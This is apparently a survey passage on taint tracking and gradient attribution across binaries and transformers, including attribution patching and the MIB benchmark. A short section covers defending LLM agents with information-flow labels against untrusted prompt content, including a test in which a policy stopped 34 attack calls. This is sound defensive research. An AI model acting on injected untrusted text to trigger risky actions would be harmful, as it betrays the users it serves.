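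Following every bit separately also takes a lot of computing power, so Yadegari and Debray's prototype gave separate marks only to the processor's status flags and used ordinary one-bit labels for everything else. They tested it on four small algorithms and two pieces of malware, after running all six through commercial obfuscators. Obfuscators rewrite a program to make it hard to analyse, sometimes by translating it into instructions for an invented processor and adding an emulator to run them. The next table gives the share of executed instructions that each method labelled, averaged over the six programs.

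| Obfuscator | One label per byte | One label per bit | With separate marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECryptor | 30.5% | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| VMProtect | 57.3% | 55.8% | 11.5% |

Using bit labels alone made little difference. Adding separate marks and more exact rules reduced the labelled share greatly for VMProtect and moderately for EXECryptor. Fewer labels could mean more missed influences, and Yadegari and Debray did not check this by changing the inputs. For indirect evidence, they used the labels to remove irrelevant instructions, then compared the remaining program's map of branches with that of the original. Of the three methods, separate marks gave the closest match.

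Their rule for addition nevertheless shows how a repair for over-tainting can introduce under-tainting. When the program adds a constant 1 to a labelled bit, the rule as printed labels that bit and the next one, to allow for a carry, but a carry can travel further. In 011? + 0001, where ? is the labelled bit, all four bits of the sum depend on it, but the rule labels only the two on the right.

The new method took an average of 143 seconds on the four largest recorded program runs, compared with 68 for byte labels and 176 for bit labels. Yadegari and Debray report that it gives the same labels as standard tracking on ordinary compiled programs. It therefore mostly benefits analysts of obfuscated code.

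### Rules learned by running the instruction

Chua and colleagues avoid writing rules by hand. Their tool, TaintInduce, treats each machine instruction as a black box and performs a small version of the intervention test on it. When the program reaches an instruction, TaintInduce does the following:

1. It copies the current values into a separate computation, so that the tests don't disturb the program.
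2. It changes input bits, runs the instruction again and records which output bits change.
3. It turns these observations into a rule and stores the rule for the next time the instruction appears.

TaintInduce tests a small sample of values, because trying every value of a single 64-bit register would take far too long. Chua and colleagues found that most instructions are either very sensitive to an input or not sensitive at all, so a small sample is informative. In exact mode, TaintInduce applies a rule only to the values it has observed. In generalization mode, it also applies the rule to values it hasn't tried, which is faster but can produce false labels.

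The tool learned rules for thousands of instructions on four families of processors and detected attacks on 24 known vulnerabilities. Across millions of instructions, its results matched those of libdft, TEMU and a third tracker, Triton, 93.27% of the time. Chua and colleagues attribute the disagreements to over-tainting, by the existing tools in about 6.64% of cases and by their own in 0.09%. For example, the rules for AND in libdft and Triton kept the label even when the other operand was an unlabelled 0. The comparison also revealed 17 instructions that the underlying emulator lacked or implemented incorrectly, and an error in Intel's manual.

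These percentages depend on what counts as an influence. Chua and colleagues flip one bit at a time, keeping the others at their current values. Suppose two labelled bits are both 0 and the program computes their AND. Flipping either one leaves the result at 0, so by this definition neither has an influence and the result should get no label. But an attacker who controls both bits can change the result by setting both to 1. Yan and Yin let all the labelled bits vary together, so they would require a label here. Some of the labels that Chua and colleagues count as false may therefore be correct by Yan and Yin's definition. Yan and Yin also call a rule sound if it never misses an influence, whereas Chua and colleagues call it sound if it never reports a false one.

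Learning also repairs the doubling example in some cases. If one instruction adds a register to itself, flipping a bit of that register changes both operands together. The last bit of the sum then never changes, so x2 gets no label. But if the program first copies x to another register and adds the copy, TaintInduce flips the two registers separately, because a rule learned from one instruction can't capture a relationship that an earlier instruction created. x2 then gets the false label again.

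### Propagating through selected branches

*DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) propagates labels only at branches it diagnoses as causing under-tainting, rather than at every branch or at none. This makes sense because branches differ so much in what they reveal. If a program takes a branch only when a character is "A" and then writes "A" to its output, the branch has in effect copied the character, so labelling the output restores a useful connection. If a program takes a branch whenever a file is not empty, almost everything it does afterwards depends on that branch but reveals little about the file's contents. Propagating labels at that branch would label most of the run.

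Under the intervention test, however, leaving out the second branch is a mistake, because emptying the file would change the output. A selective policy is therefore meant to track the influences an engineer cares about, even though it produces some false negatives under this stricter test.

Hough and Bell tested their own policy for branches on a benchmark built from popular real-world programs. They compared it with existing policies, including a leading method for reducing over-tainting from branches. They scored each with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of reported relationships that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of correct relationships that the tracker reports:

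$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A policy that labels everything has perfect recall but low precision, and one that labels almost nothing has the reverse, so neither gets a high F1 score. Hough and Bell's policy had the highest F1 on 43 of 48 tests, which is evidence that a policy for branches can do better than simply turning branch tracking on or off. The result depends, however, on which relationships they counted as correct.

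### Changing the program's input

The remaining method changes one input byte at a time and watches the program's branch conditions to find which bytes affect which branches, so it needs no propagation rules. Some fuzzers (testing tools that run a program on many altered inputs to make it crash) use this method to choose better alterations.

This is the intervention test that Ryan and colleagues used as their standard, so it handles most of the examples in this section without special cases. For x − x, doubling followed by AND 1, and a table of identical entries, changing the input never changes the result, so the fuzzer reports no influence. It can detect influences that pass through library functions, unusual instructions and branches, because it doesn't need to follow the steps in between. A false positive occurs only if something else differs between the runs, such as the time of day.

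The method also shares that test's weaknesses, mainly its false negatives and the number of runs it needs. It shows that a byte affects a branch but not how the influence got there, so an analyst who needs the route still needs labels.

### Repairs in current trackers

As of 2026, Shar, the JavaScript and Python tracker from the previous section, uses function summaries. Its guarantee covers only explicit flows, so it does not solve the problem of branches.

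It is less clear how widely engineers use the more ambitious repairs. In an undated notice in TaintInduce's public code repository, *taintinduce*, melynx writes that the developers are rewriting the prototype to offer an online service for different processors. Newer trackers such as AirTaint and HardTaint concentrate on speed.

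## What happens when yes-or-no labels are pushed through a transformer

The taint rules for ordinary programs, which pass labels on through copies, sums and products, apply just as well to a transformer's forward pass.

### Four tokens and two layers

In this example, a two-layer model processes a four-token prompt, and the starting vector of token 2 is labelled. In the first attention layer, position 1 can attend only to itself, so it stays unlabelled. Position 3 averages the value vectors of positions 1, 2 and 3, weighted by a softmax. Every weight is positive, so position 3 gets the label from position 2. Position 4 gets it the same way. Both would get the label even without the value vector, because their attention weights depend on the key at position 2.

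| After | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | none | label | none | none |
| Attention, layer 1 | none | label | label | label |
| MLP, layer 1 | none | label | label | label |
| Attention, layer 2 | none | label | label | label |
| MLP, layer 2 | none | label | label | label |

Labelling single entries of a vector instead of the whole vector helps only until the model multiplies the vector by a learned matrix. Each entry of the result is a weighted sum of all the entries of the vector, and trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so one labelled entry is enough to label the whole result.

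Once the residual stream has a label, it keeps that label through every later layer, because each layer only adds to the stream. A layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative, but the result is still labeled under the usual rule for addition, just as x − x is labeled whenever x is, even though it always equals zero.

If each token starts with its own label, position 1 ends with label 1, position 2 with labels 1 and 2, position 3 with labels 1 to 3, and position 4 with all four. This result only restates the causal mask, so we could have produced it without running the model. It would be the same for any other four-token prompt and for a model with random weights.

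Most of these labels are probably correct under a strict yes-or-no intervention test, since replacing token 2 nearly always shifts the final logits slightly. But they don't distinguish a comma that barely affects the output from the name the model is about to repeat.

### Where a transformer has exact zeros

If some contributions were exactly zero, the tracker could drop their labels, as the value-based rule for AND does, and the remaining labels could be more informative.

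Masks produce such zeros. Some models use sliding-window attention, in which a position attends only to a fixed number of recent positions. Suppose the window in our example covers the current position and the one before it. Layer 1 then carries the label from position 2 to position 3, and only layer 2 carries it to position 4. In a one-layer model, token 2 could not affect the output, and its label would not reach it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Sightline* that if no chain of attention links leads from a piece of the prompt to a later position, a tiny change to that piece has no effect there. If a mask blocks every chain, larger changes have no effect either, because the mask doesn't depend on what the tokens are. In practice, models that use windows often keep some layers with full attention, and one such layer is enough to connect each position to every later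 one.

Other zeros depend on the prompt. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 whenever its input is negative. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token, so the rest contribute nothing. Researchers can also create zeros by describing the model differently. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of learned directions called features, with only a few active at a time. An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of active features, one from each position. But the sum also includes terms for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and a strict tracker would have to label those too.

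A zero on the current prompt doesn't rule out an effect under a larger change, as with max(0, x − 5) in the first section. A different token might switch an inactive neuron on, activate another feature or make the router choose another expert. An unselected expert is like a branch that a program did not take, so dropping the label there misses an implicit flow. The AND rule avoids this mistake because it drops a label only at an unlabelled zero. In our example, every neuron at positions 2 to 4 computes its output from labelled values, so its zeros are labelled too and the rule removes no labels.

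Attention weights can also come close to zero without reaching it. Xu and colleagues construct a head that chooses between two positions. The first has the score $20u$, where $u$ is a number set by the text at that position, and the second has the score 0. The first position gets a weight of about 0.000000002 at $u = -1$ and almost all the weight at $u = 1$. If the two positions lead to different answers, changing $u$ from $-1$ to $1$ flips the output, even though the first position had almost no weight before the change. A tiny attention weight therefore doesn't prove that the text had no influence, but influence through only tiny weights may be rare. Xu and colleagues examined 11,746 cases in which a piece of the prompt affected the output of the language model Qwen3-8B, and in each case at least 11 heads gave that piece a weight of 0.01 or more.

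### Dropping small contributions

The obvious repair is to treat small contributions as if they were zero and to propagate a label only above some threshold. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, do this, working backwards from the sink:

1. They start with the vector from which the model makes its prediction.
2. They split it into the vectors that the model added together to produce it. At an attention layer, these are the previous stream and one term for each head and each position it attends to.
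3. They keep the terms whose importance exceeds the threshold, move to the vectors those terms came from, and repeat.

If $y = z_1 + \cdots + z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ is its proximity to $y$ divided by the total proximity of all the terms, where

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. With single numbers, if 10 is the sum of 6, 3 and 1, their importances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If 4 is the sum of 6 and −2, the importances are 1 and 0. The −2 gets no importance because it points away from the total, although removing it would raise the total to 6.

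Ferrando and Voita tested the method on GPT-2 Small with *indirect object identification*, a task that uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". With a threshold of 0.03, the surviving routes ran largely through the attention heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, along with some general-purpose heads. The general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for contrast prompts. On a batch of 50 examples, the method took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method. The overlap with the earlier findings is good evidence that the threshold keeps important heads on a well-studied task, but it doesn't measure the combined effect of everything the threshold discards.

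That combined effect can be large. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so at the twentieth token an attention layer adds 240 terms. Suppose the previous stream has an importance of 0.4 and the 240 terms share the other 0.6 equally. Each term then has an importance of 0.0025, so a threshold of 0.03 discards all 240, which together hold 60% of the total importance. Because importances sum to one, at most 33 terms can pass that threshold at any vector, however long the prompt is.

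Real models spread influence across many heads. Kamath and colleagues studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". To stop the model from repeating the name, they had to suppress a feature in roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to suppress it in fewer than half as many, so they suspect that some heads compensate when others stop attending.

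### ACC++ and its threshold on attention

Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as fixed, so their routes don't explain why a head attends where it does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which traces what makes a head attend to a particular position. ACC++ applies its threshold to the attention weight itself.

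To explain why a head attends from one position to another, ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output along the directions that the head's query and key matrices respond to. Each component-direction pair is a candidate *signal*. ACC++ ranks the signals with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. It removes the top-ranked signal, recomputes the attention weight and continues until the weight falls below the threshold. The removed signals form the explanation, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for any attention heads that produced them.

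Because the removals accumulate, ACC++ can include a group of signals that are each too weak to matter alone. This partly avoids the problem of small contributions within a head, but not across heads, because a head whose weight starts below the threshold needs no removals and so gets no explanation.

The resulting graphs are much smaller than those of the earlier version, ACC. On indirect object identification, the average graph for Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 components to 87 and from 7,086 connections to 215. The average graph for GPT-2 Small shrank from 205 components to 85 and from 639 connections to 154. Franco and colleagues require that removing the selected signals bring each traced attention weight below the threshold, which reduces the risk that a graph is smaller because it misses more. They also removed subsets of the signals from the model and found that this often affected its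 performance on the task.

The graphs also showed differences between prompts that a list of important heads would not show. In GPT-2 Small, the routes depended on which of the two names came first. One head that copies the right name to the output was active in both cases but received different signals. When the right name came second, several earlier heads marked it with a signal that Franco and colleagues automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the routes depended more on the wording of the prompt.

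A language model wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. Using a statistical test, Franco and colleagues found meaningful descriptions for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. They also choose the threshold by a rule of thumb for each model and dataset. When an MLP sends a signal, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce it, so the label is in effect lost there.

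A better threshold wouldn't solve every problem, because attention measures how much a head draws from a piece of text, not how much that text affects the model's output. Xu and colleagues give an example with two pieces of text, S0 and S1. One head gives S0 a weight of 0.6 and S1 a weight of 0.4. A second head attends only to S0 and writes −0.6 times what the first head would write if it attended only to S0. The contributions from S0 cancel, so only S1 affects the output. But every head gives S0 at least as much attention as S1, so any attention threshold that keeps S1 also keeps S0.

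### Labelling a whole model call at once

Some security researchers treat each call to the model as a single operation, much as Shar treats a built-in function it can't inspect. They give the output the labels of everything in the prompt and trace nothing inside the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an agent that gives each model response the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. *SPA* (2026) also adds the labels of any branch or loop around the call, so that an attacker can't use the model to turn untrusted text into trusted text.

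These rules are safe, but they repeat the four-token result on a larger scale. A single untrusted web page in the prompt makes the whole response untrusted, and the label then spreads to every later step that uses the response. Security researchers call this *label creep*.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) reduces over-labelling by testing which documents the model needed. After the model has answered from the full set, the system removes the documents with the more restrictive labels and measures the perplexity of the same answer. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the answer's tokens, so it rises as the answer becomes less likely. If it rises by no more than a set tolerance, the system runs the model again on the smaller set and returns the new answer with the less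 restrictive label.

The second run makes the method safe even when the influence test is wrong, because the model writes the new answer without the removed documents in its input. One narrow implicit flow remains, because the first answer could depend on any document and helps determine which documents the system keeps.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested Llama-2 models of two sizes on three sets of questions. In the first, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, and the system had to find every minimal set of documents sufficient for the answer. The other two used only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and the table gives the share of improvable labels that the system improved.

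| Test | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal records, exact sets found | 86% | 86% |
| News articles, labels improved | 57% | 39% |
| Agent conversations, labels improved | 85% | 95% |

Asking the model which documents it had used worked much worse on the first test, where 2% and 13% of the answers were exact. On the agent conversations, it improved 45% and 80% of the labels. The agent result comes from only 20 conversations in which improvement was possible. In the first two tests, Siddiqui and colleagues scored the datasets' own answers instead of model-generated ones, which makes the task easier. The best tolerance differed between datasets. On the news articles, about 23% of the smaller model's improvements left out a label that the correct answer needed. The second run keeps such an answer safe but may make it worse.

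Sightline, Xu and colleagues' tool, keeps the original answer and selects which labels to remove from it. It runs the prompt and answer through the model once and records how much attention each head gives to each input while producing the answer. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled examples, turns these measurements into a score. It can give some heads negative weight, which lets it handle cases like S0 and S1.

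Xu and colleagues then calibrate the cut-off. They draw one input that affected an answer from each of about 1,000 groups of related code repositories and set the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score, so about 1% of the inputs that matter should fall below it. On four models, Sightline missed about 1% of real influences and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false labels that the merge-everything rule produces.

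Xu and colleagues decided which influences were real mainly by a majority vote of three language models given the prompt and the answer, not by changing the input. As a check that didn't depend on those votes, they planted unique names, words, numbers and web links in prompts. The answer repeated the planted value in 476 cases, and Sightline detected the influence in all of them. But copying is the easiest kind of influence to detect.

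The 1% is also an average over calls that resemble the calibration examples, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't. Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on an agent under attack, with the permitted miss rate set at 5%. It removed half the false labels, and a policy that blocks risky actions with untrusted labels stopped all 34 attack calls. But they calibrated it on other episodes from the same attack benchmark, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a new kind of attack.

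## Gradient attribution and attribution patching

Yes-or-no taint labels spread to almost everything in a transformer, so researchers need a way to measure how much each part matters. Gradient attribution methods calculate this from the gradients computed in a backward pass.

### From slopes to scores

Suppose the metric is M = 3x + 0.1y, where x and y are two values inside a model. On the current prompt, x is 1 and y is 100. On a second prompt, which serves as the baseline, x is −1 and y is 98. Three common methods score the two values differently:

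| Method | Score for x | Score for y |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |

Researchers plot an image classifier's plain gradient over the pixels as a saliency map (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). Gradient times input estimates how far the metric M would fall if a value became zero. It ranks y first because y is large, although y barely changes between the two prompts. Multiplying the gradient by each value's difference from a baseline estimates how much that value contributes to the gap in M between the prompts. M is 13 on the current prompt and 6.8 on the baseline, and the scores 6 and 0.2 add up to that gap of 6.2.

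All six numbers are exact because M is linear. In a nonlinear model, the slope changes between one value and another, so Integrated Gradients averages it. Attribution patching uses only the slope at the starting point, and its baseline is the component's activation on the contrast prompt.

### The attribution-patching formula

In the patching effect, $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$, the change $\delta$ is $a' - a$, the contrast activation minus the clean one. A Taylor expansion writes the metric after the change as its value before the change, plus the slope times the change, plus terms of second order and higher:

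$$M(a + \delta) = M(a) + \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta + \cdots$$

Subtracting $M(a)$ from both sides leaves the patching effect on the left. If we drop the higher-order terms, we get the estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a) = \sum_i (a'_i - a_i)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}.$$

The index $i$ runs over the entries of the activation vector, and $\partial M / \partial a_i$ is the slope of the metric with respect to entry $i$, computed on the clean run. The dropped terms are the linearization error.

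Take a component with only two entries. Its clean activation is (2, −1), its contrast activation is (1, 1), and the gradient on the clean run is (0.5, 0.3). The change is (−1, 2), so the estimate is

$$(-1)(0.5) + (2)(0.3) = -0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1.$$

If the metric is the log probability of "Spain", attribution patching predicts that the swap will raise it by 0.1. The contributions of the two entries have opposite signs, and each is much larger in magnitude than the total. Gradient times input gives the same component a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, which predicts that setting the component to zero would lower the metric by 0.7. Both predictions could be right because they concern different replacements.

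### Why three passes are enough

Activation patching needs a new forward pass for each component, but the formula needs only $a$, $a'$ and the gradient. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives $a$ for every component, and one on the contrast prompt gives every $a'$. One backward pass gives every gradient, because it works from the last layer to the first and reuses the gradients from later layers. Each component's estimate then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

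Nanda estimates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster. He calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because a careful researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

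An attention layer's score is also the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores for heads in different layers can't be added in the same way. On the contrast prompt, the output of a head in layer 8 already reflects the outputs of the heads in layer 7, so adding their scores can count the same influence twice.

Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt pair's estimate before averaging over many pairs, so a component that raises the metric on one pair and lowers it on another still gets a high score.

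### Scoring connections and building a circuit

A component's score doesn't show which later components use its output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the connections instead, which they call edges. To patch an edge, a researcher changes what one later component receives from an earlier one and leaves everything else that reads the earlier output alone. Because a later component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, the slope with respect to one term of that sum equals the slope with respect to the whole. The edge from a component with output $a$ to a later component $v$ therefore gets the score

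$$\hat{\Delta}_{a \to v} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial r_v},$$

where $r_v$ is the input that $v$ reads. One backward pass gives this slope for every $v$, so the same three passes cover all the edges.

Suppose two later components read the output of our two-entry component. The gradients at their inputs are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.3), which add up to the full gradient of (0.5, 0.3). The edges get scores of −0.5 and 0.6. Someone who looked only at the component's total score of 0.1 could dismiss it and miss two much stronger connections.

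A *circuit* is a small set of components and edges that accounts for a behaviour. In edge attribution patching, Syed and colleagues sort the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top k. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes choosing k by binary search to find the smallest set of edges that reaches a desired value of the metric.

Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. It recovered the circuits better than ACDC, the automated patching method, on two of the three. On the third, ACDC did better with one of its two metrics. They also compared estimated and measured effects on a task about completing the documentation of Python functions, and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). So the method can pick out many of the right edges even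 when its estimates of their effects are poor, though Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-built circuits are an imperfect standard. On the Python task, running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the surviving edges worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

### Choices that change the scores

The contrast prompt has the most direct effect on the scores, because a component with the same activation on both prompts gets a score of exactly zero. If the prompts differ only in which of two names is repeated, the scores can show how the model picks the name but not how it recognises that a name should come next. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB* that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the replacement is a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

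The choice of metric can also make every score zero. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and never negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues avoid it for this reason. A common alternative is the logit difference, the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Kramár and colleagues note that this metric is linear in the final logits, which may favour attribution patching, but that it depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks.

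The direction of patching affects both what the patch tests and which run the gradient comes from. Suppose a behaviour requires two components, A and B, and both are inactive on the contrast prompt. Disabling either one in the clean run stops the behaviour, but restoring only one in the contrast run does not bring it back. If A or B alone is enough, disabling one does not stop the behaviour, but restoring one brings it back. The estimate for clean-into-contrast patching uses the gradient from the contrast run. If that gradient were (0.1, 0.4) for our two-entry component, the estimate would be 1 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.7, whereas reversing the sign of the estimate for the other direction would give −0.1.

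Attribution patching usually estimates the effects of small components better than those of large ones. Nanda compared estimated and measured effects in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The two agreed well for attention heads and their queries, keys and values, but badly for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. Replacing the entire stream is a large change, and layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each component reads it, responds nonlinearly to large changes. Nanda found good agreement for the later MLPs, but in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.006 for MLP outputs over 100 prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary activation patching for whole layers, since there are often few enough of them to make it practical.

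### How the method differs from taint tracking

| | Taint tracking | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | forwards, as the program runs | backwards from the metric, after the run |
| One analysis covers | the chosen sources and every possible sink | every component and one metric |
| Where routes meet | union of the labels | signed sum of the effects |
| Result | yes or no for each source | size and direction of a predicted change |
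| Change in question | any change to the source | one particular replacement |

Taint tracking works forward, which suits a security engineer who knows where untrusted data enters and wants to watch many places where it could do harm. Once the labels exist, another sink needs only another check, while keeping another source distinct takes more memory. An interpretability researcher has one output to explain and perhaps billions of candidate components, so working backward is more suitable. Scoring another component takes almost no extra computation, but a second metric requires a second backward pass.

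The union and the signed sum differ when routes cancel. For x − x, the union keeps the label, which is a false positive. The slopes along the two routes are 1 and −1, so their sum is correctly zero. But in a nonlinear model, slopes can cancel at the current value even though a larger change would affect the output. The signed sum then gives a false negative that the union would have avoided.

The sign of the score also separates components that help with the task from those that work against it, whereas a taint label would mark both the same way. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, some heads copy the right name to the output and others work against it. Syed and colleagues found that edges from the copying heads mostly had negative scores, because patching them lowers the logit difference, while edges from the opposing heads mostly had positive scores.

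### Why a missed component costs more than a false alarm

Both Nanda and Kramár et al. recommend patching components individually, starting from the top of the ranking. This exposes false positives but leaves components near the bottom untested.

Suppose that five components matter, and that attribution patching ranks them 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th and 50,000th. A researcher who checks components in rank order, using one forward pass for each, will have found four of the five after seven passes. The other three passes rule out the false positives at ranks 3, 5 and 6. Finding the fifth component would take another 49,993 passes, and the researcher will almost certainly stop long before then, because nothing in the results so far suggests that it exists.

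Kramár and colleagues built this asymmetry into their evaluation. They counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects, including the compute used to produce the ranking. By this measure, attribution patching beat every other approach they tried, such as patching in random order or patching large blocks of components and then searching the most important blocks. They didn't measure how closely the estimates matched the true sizes or how common false positives were, because the later checks would correct both.

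In taint tracking, false positives are harder to dismiss. A false alarm from TaintCheck interrupts legitimate work before anyone can investigate it.

Some false positives in attribution patching are components that the model does use. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when an earlier head fails, so patching the earlier head may barely change the output. The linear estimate doesn't capture this compensation properly and is likely to give the earlier head a high score anyway. A researcher who checks that score with the intervention test and discards the head as a false positive will overlook its role in the model.

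### Use in 2025 and 2026

*When Attribution Patching Lies* describes attribution patching as a standard step for finding circuits, with direct interventions used only on a short list of candidates. The best public comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

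MIB turns each method's scores into circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. For each circuit $C$, it replaces everything outside the circuit with contrast activations and computes the faithfulness

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full model has a faithfulness of 1. The benchmark then measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across all the circuit sizes, so lower results are better. The table shows the three cases in which Mueller and colleagues could also afford to patch every edge exactly.

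| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

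Edge attribution patching did well, and the version with Integrated Gradients was the best overall. Information flow routes, Ferrando and Voita's method of following contributions above a threshold, did much worse. Circuits made of whole components scored poorly, partly because MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes the circuits large.

Oddly, the estimate beat the exact measurement. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching was so slow that they ran it on too few examples. They also note that it tests one edge at a time, whereas a circuit depends on what happens when many edges change together. Attribution patching has the same limitation. MIB therefore shows that the estimates are useful for choosing circuits, but not that they match the patching effects.

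Later entries mostly improve the ranking by combining or filtering scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the MIB benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three versions of edge attribution patching and a method that learns which edges to remove. On a second MIB measure, which rewards circuits for performing the task well, the combined method scored 2.43 for GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, compared with 1.85 for edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign kept changing. Its circuits matched the full model closely in most cases, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B their distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.

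Other researchers change the backward pass. RelP (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants when it computes the slopes. It still needs only three passes, and it raised the correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to score individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". In tests on the unmodified model, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost completely. When there are no contrast prompts, the paper uses zero as the baseline, which turns the score back into gradient times input. This makes the method usable on ordinary text.

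## Taint labels and gradients measured on the same programs

Engineers usually test taint trackers on programs, and researchers test gradient methods on neural networks, so their error rates are hard to compare. In a 2021 USENIX Security paper, Ryan and colleagues ran both on the same programs and scored them against the same input changes. This required a way to compute gradients through a program, which they call *proximal gradient analysis*.

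### Derivatives for integer and bitwise operations

Ordinary derivatives are of little use for many machine instructions. For example, x AND 4 stays the same for several values of x and then jumps, so its derivative is zero on the flat stretches and undefined at the jumps.

Proximal gradients come from optimisation theory, where the proximal operator of a function $f$ at a point $v$ is

$$\mathrm{prox}_f(v) = \arg\min_u \left( f(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}(u - v)^2 \right).$$

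The proximal operator picks a point $u$ near $v$ that makes $f$ small. Comparing $f$ at the two points gives a kind of slope, even if $f$ is flat or jumps between them. Ryan and colleagues apply this idea to program operations by trying each operation on nearby inputs.

The distance between those inputs depends on the derivative so far. Suppose a value $v$ enters an operation $f$, and $d$ is the derivative of $v$ with respect to the source, so that raising the source by 1 raises $v$ by about $d$. The method samples $f$ at $v + kd$ for small positive and negative whole numbers $k$. If it uses the sample at $k$, the derivative it passes on is

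$$d_{\text{new}} = \frac{f(v + kd) - f(v)}{k}.$$

At x = 5, x AND 4 equals 4. It is still 4 at x = 4 and x = 6, but 0 at x = 3, two steps down. The derivative is therefore (0 − 4)/(−2) = 2.

The step size matters when operations follow one another. Ryan and colleagues compare two short programs, one that doubles x and one that multiplies it by 4, each of which then takes the remainder after division by 4. This is what happens at x = 3:

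| | Double first | Multiply by 4 first |
|---|---|---|
| Value entering the remainder | 6 | 12 |
| Incoming derivative | 2 | 4 |
| Values sampled | 4, 6, 8 | 8, 12, 16 |
| Remainders | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Influence of x | yes | no |

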